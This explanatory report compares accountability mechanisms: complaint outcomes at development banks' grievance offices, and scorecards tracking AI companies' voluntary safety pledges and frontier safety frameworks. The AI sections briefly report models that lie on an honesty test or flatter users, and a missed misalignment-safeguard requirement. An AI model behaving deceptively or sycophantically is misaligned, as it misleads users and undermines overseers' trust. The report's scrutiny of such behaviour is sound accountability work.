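The SEC's case concerned the accuracy of Vale's statements, so in principle the SEC could have brought the same charges if the dam had held. Investors would still have relied on certificates that Vale had allegedly obtained by fraud. The claimants in Munich have to connect the certificate to the deaths. They argue that refusing to certify the dam would have led to evacuations, restrictions on the mine and warnings to people downstream. The 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are seeking more than €600 million and do not expect a ruling before 2027.

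## What follows a finding, measured over many cases

Unlike the court in Munich, a development bank's complaints office cannot order anyone to pay compensation. People who complain to one therefore depend on what the bank or its client promises, and on whether they keep their promises. The Philippine coal plants are an example of how this can fail, but one case cannot show how often it does.

Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) appears to be the first attempt to count the results across many banks. It covers all 2,270 complaints filed with 16 complaints offices up to 2022 and includes 45 interviews about 25 of them.

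### From complaint to commitment

The researchers followed each complaint through four stages. Suppose villagers complain that a new road has cut them off from their well. The complaint is eligible if the office accepts it. If the office then publishes an investigation report, or the villagers and the road company sign a mediated agreement, the complaint has produced an output. A promise by the bank or the company to dig a new well is a commitment, and the researchers count it as completed when a public document records that the well exists. Accountability Counsel's staff and students from a Yale human rights clinic reviewed the commitments during 2022, according to Accountability Console's *Are complaints delivering remedy?*

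Accountability Counsel's earlier brief, *Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm?*, gives the clearest breakdown by stage, though it used a slightly different set of complaints. The percentages in the table are calculated from the brief's counts.

| Stage | Complaints | Lost since the previous stage | Share with a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed complaints | 1,897 | – | 14% |
| Eligible | 710 | 63% | 37% |
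| Investigation report or mediated agreement | 495 | 30% | 53% |
| Commitment made | 260 | 47% | 100% |
| Remedial action taken | 155 | 40% | – |

The same 260 complaints can represent a success rate of 14, 37 or 53 per cent, depending on the total they are divided by. The full study is best known for finding that only 15 per cent of closed complaints led to any identifiable commitment, and 10 per cent to a completed one. Elsewhere it gives 255 of 1,796 complaints (14 per cent) and 280 of 2,147 (13 per cent), but these differences hardly matter.

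The discrepancies are larger for eligible complaints. The study's summary reports that 46 per cent had a commitment and 31 per cent had a completed one, but its main text puts the completed share at 43 per cent (193 of 448). The main text counts complaints that an office later merged, which may explain some of the difference. The study also reports that more than 80 per cent of complaints that finish an investigation or mediation produce a commitment, compared with 53 per cent in the brief. The higher figure excludes the European Investment Bank, whose management does not have to publish an action plan when its complaints office finds fault. The brief does not mention this exclusion.

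Someone deciding whether to complain should probably look at the 15 per cent, because the office may not accept their case. But the figure is a poor measure of how banks respond to findings, since most of the complaints it counts never reached an investigation. Some rejections are also reasonable, such as when the bank never financed the project. Accountability Counsel doubts that offices apply their eligibility rules consistently, and it expects the vast majority of eligible complaints to produce tangible results. That seems too high, because a fair investigation will sometimes clear the bank.

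Accountability Counsel represents complainants and has an interest in stronger complaints offices. Accountability Console's *Charting the path of every single complaint* (2024), from the same group, describes the group's work as advising communities on how to use these offices. The researchers did not prioritise interviewing staff of the banks or the offices, since official documents often recorded their views already. They chose cases that seemed to have gone well, reached most interviewees through civil society groups, and left out some people whom an interview might have retraumatised. The interviews therefore cannot show what is typical, but the selection probably favours better outcomes. Even so, interviewees in 84 per cent of the cases mentioned retaliation, violence or threats, and in half of the cases they complained of poor follow-up.

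Relying on public records could bias the results in either direction. The records omit informal settlements, which matter at the World Bank's Inspection Panel because it closes about as many complaints outside its formal process as within it. But banks and their complaints offices wrote most of the records, and banks have a reason to say they kept their promises.

### Completed on paper

The study tracked 1,758 commitments and counted 900 (51 per cent) as completed. Banks or clients cancelled 6 per cent and had left another 12 per cent unfinished when monitoring ended. The rest were still planned or under way, or had no known status.

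This count weights all commitments equally, whether they are for a staff manual or a house. Banks and clients completed 61 per cent of their commitments on internal matters such as procedures, guidance and training, but 46 per cent of those on compensation and 40 per cent of those on livelihoods. Mediation produced 50 of the 69 commitments to pay cash, while investigations produced 169 of the 176 commitments to change a bank's processes. Villagers who need money may therefore do better in mediation.

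Complaints about World Bank projects had one of the highest completion rates, at 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for CAO. But the World Bank's figure comes mainly from its own management. Since 2020 the Inspection Panel has been able to verify action plans independently, but only in certain cases and with the board's approval.

A geothermal project at Olkaria in Kenya displaced a Maasai community, and the World Bank's Inspection Panel found deficiencies in the resettlement. The Bank's management later reported that it had completed every action in its plan, and noted that five more houses had been built for families left out of the original resettlement. Residents told Accountability Counsel that 14 families had needed to move and that the new houses were inadequate. Both accounts could be accurate, because management could complete its plan without providing adequate housing for every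 family that needed it.

### Nineteen actions, rated twice

CAO used to give each action a single rating that combined delivery with results. In its March 2026 monitoring report, it began to rate the two separately. CAO now rates an action as implemented if IFC delivered it as specified, and as effective if evidence shows that it corrected or materially reduced the non-compliance or the harm. GAO closed its one implemented recommendation on evidence of delivery alone.

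| Case | Action or subject | Implemented? | Effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tata Tea, India | General supervision of the company | No | No |
| Tata Tea, India | Housing, water and sanitation | Partly | Partly |
| Tata Tea, India | Wages | Yes | Partly |
| Tata Tea, India | Freedom of association and grievances | Partly | No |
| Tata Tea, India | Child labour | Yes | Partly |
| Tata Tea, India | Pesticides | Partly | Partly |
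| Tata Tea, India | Security guards | Partly | Too early to judge |
| Tata Tea, India | Jobs for workers displaced by a fisheries project | Yes | Yes |
| Tata Tea, India | Standard on Indigenous Peoples | No | No |
| Tata Tea, India | Workers' share scheme | Partly | No |
| Tata Tea, India | Consultation and disclosure | No | No |
| Tata Tea, India | Study of the tea sector | No | No |
| Hydropower fund, Guatemala | Study of remaining harm | Yes | No |
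| RCBC, Philippines | Bank's management system | Partly | No |
| RCBC, Philippines | Harm from coal plants | Partly | No |
| RCBC, Philippines | Greenhouse gas emissions | No | No |
| Transmission line, Panama | Regular meetings with complainants | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission line, Panama | Advice on environmental and social gaps | Yes | No |
| Axzon, Ukraine | Offer of help to a former client | Yes | No |

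IFC implemented seven of the 19 actions, partly implemented seven and did not implement five. CAO rated two effective, four partly effective and 12 not effective, and found it too early to judge one. Implementing an action did not ensure that it was effective, since only two of the seven implemented actions were fully effective. One was a series of meetings in Panama, which IFC had promised after a board discussion rather than in response to a specific finding. The other gave permanent jobs to 38 tea workers and was the only action in the table that fully corrected a finding.

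These figures are not a success rate for CAO, because 12 of the 19 rows come from one case and the cases that IFC resolved and CAO closed in earlier years do not appear. Some rows were also never promises. IFC's 2016 plan for the tea estates contained no specific action on child labour, security guards or the Indigenous Peoples standard. CAO still rated the child labour row as implemented because IFC had confirmed that the company had a policy against child labour, which stretches the definition of "implemented".

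### Tata Tea

Amalgamated Plantations, formerly Tata Tea, runs 25 tea estates in Assam and West Bengal with more than 28,000 permanent workers. About 155,000 people live on its land. In 2006, IFC approved an investment of $7.8 million for a 19.9 per cent stake, under a plan to let employees own shares. An international union of food workers complained about incidents on two estates, and in 2013 three non-governmental organisations complained on behalf of workers on three others. CAO found in 2016 that IFC had not made sure that the company met IFC's standards on housing, health, pesticides and several other matters.

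IFC responded with a draft plan of 44 points. The company's board approved it but added that shareholders would have to help pay for it. Water and sanitation improvements were due by March 2019 and housing by March 2022. In late 2025, IFC reported how much of the original shortfall had disappeared:

| Facility | Share of the shortfall made good |
|---|---|
| Toilets | 52% |
| Bathrooms | 32% |
| Houses | 24% |
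| Kitchens | 8% |
| Cement drains | 4% |

The company had run short of money, and government programmes accounted for most of the recent work. Workers on the three estates said these programmes had made only a marginal difference, and most had seen no new houses since about 2016 or 2017. Their representatives also cited a 2024 report by India's national audit office, the Comptroller and Auditor General. The office studied 39 plantations, including two of this company's, and found that none had built new houses for workers in the period covered. It worked for neither IFC nor the complainants, so its finding is valuable support.

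The cost of housing is a serious obstacle. IFC's original investment equals only about $50 per resident. IFC told the complainants' representatives that it could not pay towards the improvements.

A shortage of money explains much less about the cheaper promises. IFC had promised to commission a yearly independent audit and a survey of workers, but after nine years it had done neither. It argued that an audit would add little, given the company's finances and known gaps, and that the company held three private certifications backed by outside audits. CAO replied that these did not replace an audit against IFC's own standards. The workers gave another reason for caution, saying that the staff who spray pesticides had received new protective equipment so that an auditor would see it during a visit. A survey of workers might have revealed this much sooner.

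An office can deliver what it promised without settling the underlying question, as IFC did on wages. In September 2025, it obtained an updated legal opinion, which concluded that the company paid what the state government required. The daily cash wage was 250 rupees, while the general minimum for unskilled workers in Assam was 344.80 rupees. CAO objected that the opinion included the value of benefits such as housing, which the national auditor had said should not count towards the minimum wage. CAO rated the action implemented but only partly effective.

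In 2019, IFC had also proposed a study of the whole tea sector, since many of the problems were more than a century old and not unique to this company. It later dropped the idea, citing insufficient support from other organisations. The complainants' representatives said nobody had explained what this meant.

### Exit and refusal

IFC still owns its stake in the tea company, so the failures there cannot have resulted from IFC's exit. In three of the other four cases, IFC's relationship with the client had ended. Those three cases accounted for six of the 19 actions, and CAO rated five of the six not effective. Where IFC remained invested, CAO rated seven of 13 actions not effective.

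The comparison is too small to prove that exit was responsible, and the order of events differs between cases. IFC left RCBC after the bank had refused to cooperate. In Ukraine, IFC sold its investment in Axzon, a pig farming company, in 2021. It returned to offer advice only after CAO's investigation, and Axzon declined. CAO rated the action as implemented because IFC had made the offer, but as not effective because the risks to nearby villages remained. CAO then closed its monitoring of the project because it saw no reasonable prospect of further action. A case may therefore be closed because people have received a remedy or because none is expected.

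Other banks have left in similar circumstances. Accountability Counsel heard about early exits in six of its 25 cases. In São José dos Campos in Brazil, the complaints office of the Inter-American Development Bank found that living conditions in one settlement had worsened during the nine years the bank was involved in a resettlement plan. The bank then told residents that it was no longer financing the project. In Pakistan, the Asian Development Bank cancelled a loan for a sewage project after complaints about how the authorities had taken land. Cancelling the loan may have prevented further harm, but it also removed the bank's means of getting the existing harm repaired.

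Some complainants want a bank to withdraw. In 2000, the Inspection Panel found apparent policy violations in the preparation of a World Bank project in the Chinese province of Qinghai, which a Tibetan rights group had opposed. The Chinese government dropped that part of the project instead of carrying out expensive further studies. This can be a good result for people trying to prevent a project, but those who have already lost land or income usually need the bank to stay.

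Accountability Counsel recommends exit plans drawn up with the community, contingency funds for remedies and higher contractual penalties for clients that leave early. The penalties would have to be in the contract from the start, much as Enel's were. A contingency fund could also have helped at the tea estates, where IFC stayed but nobody had set money aside. IFC published its approach to responsible exit in October 2024 and applied it to RCBC the following year, but still decided to sell.

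### Advice and studies

In Panama, IFC advised the state transmission company on a 330-kilometre power line that would affect Indigenous communities. IFC's agreement with the company required it only to "make best efforts" to apply IFC's standards. IFC repeatedly explained how to consult the communities and obtain their consent, and the World Bank Group's president raised the matter with the company. The company completed its environmental and social assessment without following the advice. New management later withdrew the assessment and gave the line a lower priority. The complainants fear that the project could restart without IFC's involvement.

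In Guatemala, IFC had invested in a fund that owned a planned hydropower plant. Protests halted the project, and in 2013 two children and a former worker died in violence connected with the dispute. When CAO published its findings in 2017, IFC replied that most potential effects had never occurred because the plant had never been built, and it promised no action on the project. CAO could keep the case open only because its older rules applied. IFC later responded with a study, for which it hired a consultant in 2020.

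The consultant concluded that failures to apply IFC's standards had not caused the problems residents described: divisions in the community, arrest warrants and the loss of land where some had grown food. The consultant did not speak to the complainants or the affected communities because, IFC explained, the case was sensitive and it did not want to raise expectations. CAO rated the study as implemented but not effective, since IFC could not know whether it was accurate without asking the people concerned. When residents later wanted to buy the land, IFC gave their representatives the fund's contact details but declined to mediate.

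### IFC's control over the outcome

IFC argues that it cannot control everything its clients or governments do. At the tea estates, it said the remaining improvements would proceed at the pace of government programmes. In Panama, it considered its commitments complete because it had given the advice. CAO partly accepts this reasoning, and adopted separate ratings to recognise work IFC had done when the result depended on factors outside IFC's direct control.

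The argument is strongest in Panama, where IFC was only an adviser. It is much weaker at the tea estates, where IFC could have surveyed workers without the Indian government's help and commissioned the audit itself. In Guatemala, IFC chose not to have the consultant interview residents. IFC had also decided earlier which clients to finance and what to put in its agreements with them, so a lack of control may partly reflect a weak contract.

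### Do findings prevent harm elsewhere?

A finding that does little for the complainants could still make a bank more careful with its next project. Several of the people Accountability Counsel interviewed said that this was one of their aims. CAO looks for such effects by monitoring "systemic" actions, which are changes to IFC's general procedures. Its March 2026 report covers ten of these:

| Rating | Number of systemic actions |
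|---|---|
| Implemented | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 2 |
| Not yet implemented | 1 |
| Effective | 1 |
| Too early, or not enough evidence, to judge the effect | 7 |
| Effect impossible to evaluate | 2 |

The effective action was new guidance for staff who advise on public-private partnerships. CAO reviewed five projects where staff had used the guidance and considered the staff's work adequate. This is reasonable evidence of better preparation, but it does not show that fewer people were harmed.

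CAO's reasons for not rating the other actions show how hard deterrence is to measure. IFC had promised that social specialists would help to review complicated investments in banks and funds, but it does not track which reviews included one. It had also introduced training on what to do when a project changes during preparation. To test it, CAO would have to wait for several rounds of training and then see how staff handled such changes. IFC was also supposed to finish a revised handbook on labour risks by June 2020, but still had not done so in March 2026.

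There is better evidence that complaints can change the project they concern. *Beyond Remedies* (Gutierrez and Berry, 2026) describes how complaints offices have helped halt or reshape projects that posed imminent risks. In Uganda, people affected by the Bujagali dam told Accountability Counsel that intimidation stopped immediately after the World Bank sent the client a strongly worded letter. But in both examples, the bank or its complaints office was already paying attention to the project. Deterrence would require managers to behave differently at projects without a complaint.

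A proper test would compare similar projects before and after a major finding, or at banks with stronger and weaker complaints offices. The number of complaints would be a misleading measure of harm, because it might rise when more people hear of the office or fall when people fear retaliation. A bank might also respond to criticism by avoiding difficult projects, which another lender could then finance with weaker safeguards. The bank's record would improve, but the villagers might be worse off.

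Berrada and colleagues could compare bond issuers with other companies because emissions can be measured every year. Harm to people near a dam or plantation is much harder to compare. Even promises made after a complaint are hard to follow, since Accountability Counsel found no complaints office that tracked them publicly and systematically across all its cases.

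## AI safety pledges scored from public documents

Accountability Counsel could not find a complaints office with a full public tracker of promises, but outside researchers have built several trackers for AI companies. These trackers rely almost entirely on what the companies choose to publish. The first comprehensive one, by Wang and colleagues, scores 16 companies on the eight commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. It uses only documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024.

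### From eight commitments to 480 scores

The White House text did not specify how much a company had to do to keep a commitment, so the researchers took phrases from the text and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which they call an indicator. Each commitment produced two to seven indicators, for a total of 30, which gave 480 scores across 16 companies. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found a public document showing that the company met it, and 0 if they did not. Narrow questions leave less to the scorer's judgement than a sliding scale would, but a company that does the minimum gets the same mark as one that does far more.

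To find evidence, the researchers collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and model cards (documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails). They then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to run a query on each indicator for each company, and reviewed the pages it returned. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. The team calls this substantial agreement, but two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The whole team discussed the 117 disagreements, which average about seven per company. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total.

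### Scoring the seventh commitment

In the seventh commitment, companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy, protect children and manage AI risks proactively. The researchers made four indicators out of this, but none specifically for the last promise, which is so broad that almost any safety work would satisfy it.

| Indicator | What the company had to show | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
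|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety teams | A named team with the resources or authority to deal with risks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety research | Research or tools for safeguards and safety tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Privacy | Steps to reduce privacy risks from users' prompts or stored data | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Children | Work against child sexual abuse material, for example with specialist organisations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
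| Score | | 100% | 75% | 50% |

OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team and gave it a zero. Anthropic had declared faster safety work a company-wide goal, but that did not count either. OpenAI earned its privacy point with a page explaining how it aims to limit personal information in training and in its models' answers. The researchers did not test whether OpenAI achieves this aim.

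The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This kept the scoring consistent, but they question whether commitments as vague as this one mean much.

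### What the companies scored

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. These one-point gaps are small, given that the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. Apple came last with four indicators (13 per cent), but it signed only in July 2024 and had five months to publish evidence, while the first seven signatories had well over a year.

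| Commitment | Indicators | Average | OpenAI | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by simulated attack (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% | 100% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% | 100% | 25% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 67% | 0% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 71% | 14% |
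| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 75% | 50% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 67% | 0% |

Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for reporting flaws has two, so public reporting counts for more than three times as much. If all eight commitments count equally, the average falls to 49 per cent and Microsoft overtakes Google.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The researchers' headline average for protecting weights is 17 per cent, with 11 companies on zero. Their detailed scores average 23 per cent, with ten companies on zero. The difference is due entirely to Palantir, a software company that does not appear to build frontier models of its own. Palantir gets full marks by default in the detailed scores but zero in the headline average. The overall average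 of 53 per cent includes the default marks.

Default points also explain much of the high result for marking audio and images. A company whose main model produced neither received all four points. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, and half of Palantir's 14 came from either kind of default. Wang and colleagues recommend writing future commitments for a particular company or type of company, which would avoid the problem.

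The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. Part of the gap comes from the scoring method, because membership helped companies earn points on two indicators about sharing information. The rest may be because members have better practices, or just because they tend to publish more.

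### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, though it may have done so. The companies had agreed to publish proof only in the commitment on public reporting. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received a zero in that category because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. OpenAI received a zero for detecting insider threats because the researchers found no evidence of a programme, although it may have had one.

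An auditor with the power to demand documents could tell these situations apart. To check how weights are protected, the auditor could ask who can copy them, compare that list with people's jobs, and read the access records for a sample of days. GAO used its access to documents at the Southern Tanzania Elephant Program and found more safeguards than the programme's funder knew about. WWF's panel, which also had internal documents, found that managers had decided on an investigation but never carried it out. A search of public documents would probably have missed both.

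A score of 1 is also weaker evidence than an auditor's positive finding. Amazon earned a point for securing model weights by describing its security practices, and nobody outside the company had to confirm the description.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing any evidence. They defend relying on public documents on the grounds that the companies made these promises very publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. They add that the method is fair because each company controls its own score by deciding what to publish. They accept that disclosing every security measure could help a thief, but each indicator on model weights was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could disclose more without harm.

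This is a good argument for more disclosure, and a low score shows that the public has little basis for relying on a promise. But it does not answer the question in the study's title, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Another drawback is that a company could raise its score by writing a web page about what it already does. The researchers' preferred remedy is for future commitments to require each company to report, for instance after six months, what it did about each promise.

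Another option is to ask the companies, as a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* did in 2024. Six of the first seven signatories replied. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with hers. This is mildly reassuring, but in both cases the companies chose what to reveal.

Missing public evidence is a stronger sign of a broken promise for some commitments than for others. A reward for reporting flaws works only if outsiders know about it, so the eight companies that scored no points for this commitment probably offered little. If a company promised to publish something and a thorough search does not find it, the company almost certainly did not publish it.

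### Scorecards of 2025 and 2026

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added further signatories that month, so trackers of these commitments do not all cover the same companies.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original 16 companies and concluded that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every component of the promise. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, included Meta and xAI in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its list of companies with a published policy, though it marked xAI's as a draft. Both can be right, because METR recorded whether a document existed, while The Midas Project compared it with what the company had promised.

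Mistral and Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed as Zhipu, are simpler cases. More than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recorded no published framework at either company. Both clearly broke the pledge, and outsiders could establish this without access to the companies.

A company can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the text of 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study for the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so each could raise its score a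 good deal by copying the others.

No company scored 25 per cent or more for defining its risk tolerance, which is the likelihood and severity of harm that it will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. In most frameworks, companies wrote only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would act "as appropriate". An auditor would struggle to find a breach of such commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, but conclude that outsiders often cannot determine whether companies have kept these commitments.

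The July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, is broader. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and press reports up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades but keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

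Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's average of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, although the index lists OpenAI with a C+ in one place.

| Scorecard | What it scores | Evidence | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Eight commitments to the White House | The companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 | 80% |
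| Stelling and colleagues | What safety frameworks commit companies to | The text of the frameworks | 34% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices in six areas | Public documents, press reports and a survey, up to June 2026 | C+ |

Anthropic's three results differ mainly because the scorecards measure different things. It had published evidence for most of what it promised the White House, but its framework fell far short of the standards that SaferAI took from older industries. Scorecards with similar criteria can also produce different marks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its own section on safety frameworks but left the grading to its experts, who gave Anthropic a B-. Anthropic had revised its framework between the two assessments, so SaferAI and the institute may have graded different versions.

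The disagreement over Meta and children is sharper. Wang and colleagues gave Meta full marks on this point for its partnerships. One of the institute's experts called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375 million. The score reflects a step Meta took, while the criticism concerns what happened to children. CAO makes a similar distinction when it rates separately whether an action was implemented and whether it was effective. The institute could consider the jury's finding because it accepts evidence from outside the companies.

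Wang and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute also treat missing evidence differently. Wang and colleagues gave a zero to companies that had disclosed nothing about protecting their model weights. The institute says it cannot assess this protection because companies rarely disclose it, so it looks at how they test for cybersecurity risks instead. It also has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

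A company can get a poor grade in the index without having broken a promise, because some indicators cover things that companies had never promised, such as answering the institute's survey or endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. The index is better evidence of how a company compares with its competitors than of whether it kept its promises.

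### Disputes over particular releases

Scorecards cover many promises briefly, but a dispute over one model can show exactly where a company's conduct departs from its promise. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes several disputes that The Midas Project has followed. Her article supports stricter rules and reports the companies' replies only briefly.

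xAI's first framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months late. It barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

A precise number settled the matter for Enel's bondholders but not here, because xAI also decided which models the number covered. xAI kept its promise, however unwise the exception, if the framework already exempted coding models, but if xAI added the exception only after seeing the score, the threshold failed the first time it was tested. Gallagher argues that the exception makes little sense, since the risk of losing control may be greater with models that carry out tasks on their own. The Future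 of Life Institute's experts later found no procedure at xAI linking its thresholds to decisions about releasing models.

Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

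The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also run further tests and that they showed the release was safe. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along.

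Her inference is plausible but unproven, because a mode that uses more computing time on each question can score higher without a new underlying model. With or without a new model, a rise of more than 50 percentage points looks like a material increase in performance, so the earlier evaluations alone would hardly have been enough. But the passage she quotes from the framework requires Google to carry out evaluations and does not mention publishing them. If Google's second reply is accurate, Google may have kept the promise without leaving public evidence. An auditor could probably settle this in an afternoon by asking for the test results and checking their dates.

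In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having high capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet this standard. The company said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

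Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, the safeguards would depend on an ability that OpenAI cannot reliably measure, so nobody could tell when the duty to apply them began. The boards settle such questions about CAO's policy, but no independent body had the authority to interpret OpenAI's framework before the release.

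### Anthropic's revised policy

The companies in these disputes could also have changed the rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause if Anthropic could not meet the safety requirements. The Future of Life Institute describes the new wording as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

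Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said one reason for the change was that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very costly slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

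Karnofsky's argument deserves to be taken seriously. A company that judges its own models may face even stronger pressure than the engineers who certified the dam at Brumadinho, because its own sales are at stake. But Anthropic could have relieved that pressure without removing the pause, by letting an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Kaplan's point is harder to answer, because a company that stops alone may let less careful developers take the lead. Even Gallagher, who criticises the revision, thinks the policy failed because it bound only Anthropic. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

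One of the institute's experts wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index recommends that Anthropic reverse the retreat, and reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Neither had defined what would trigger such a pause or who would decide.

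The institute still ranked Anthropic's revised framework first in July 2026, partly because it provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports and of whether the company follows its own procedures. But those reviews may find full compliance with a policy that now demands less. Gallagher raises the same concern about the Frontier Compliance Framework, a second document that Anthropic published to satisfy a new California law. She describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards, and thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

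No single company could rewrite the White House commitments, so Wang and colleagues could score all 16 companies against the same text, but much of that text was too vague to test. A company's own framework can be far more precise, but the company can change it whenever that precision becomes inconvenient. Enel's bonds set a precise target, and Enel could not change the terms after missing it because they were part of a contract with investors.

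Companies sometimes have good reason to rewrite a policy, since a threshold set before a certain kind of model existed may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell this from sensible revision when companies did not list and explain their changes. An outside scorer can partly solve this problem by keeping every version of a policy. The scorer could then judge a January 2026 release by the policy in force that month, and record the removal of the pause in February as a separate event.

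## Reviews with access inside AI companies

An outside scorer cannot tell whether an AI company's staff followed its safety framework without reading internal records and questioning employees. AI companies give some outsiders access, but often only to test a model, which doesn't check whether staff followed the framework.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and willingness to help with misuse. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. These findings are useful evidence about the four models, but they do not show whether OpenAI had run the tests its own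 framework required before release, or who had decided that the results of those tests were good enough.

In a compliance review, the reviewer compares what a company's staff did with what its framework says they will do, much as GAO compared USAID's monitoring with USAID's own policies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework would control the risks if everyone followed it. SaferAI's scoring of 12 frameworks was close to an adequacy review, although it covered only the text. A company that promises one weak test a year and runs it would pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

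Compliance reviews still depend partly on model testing. If a framework sets a threshold for hacking ability, the reviewer has to know whether a model crossed it, and there is no settled way to measure this. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test's settings. A reviewer may therefore be able to confirm that a company ran its test on the promised date, but not that the test would have caught a dangerous model.

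### Who reviews, and against what

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could do the work. The table gives three of their five criteria.

| Possible reviewer | Knowledge of advanced AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Ability to handle secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four largest accounting firms | Low | High | High |
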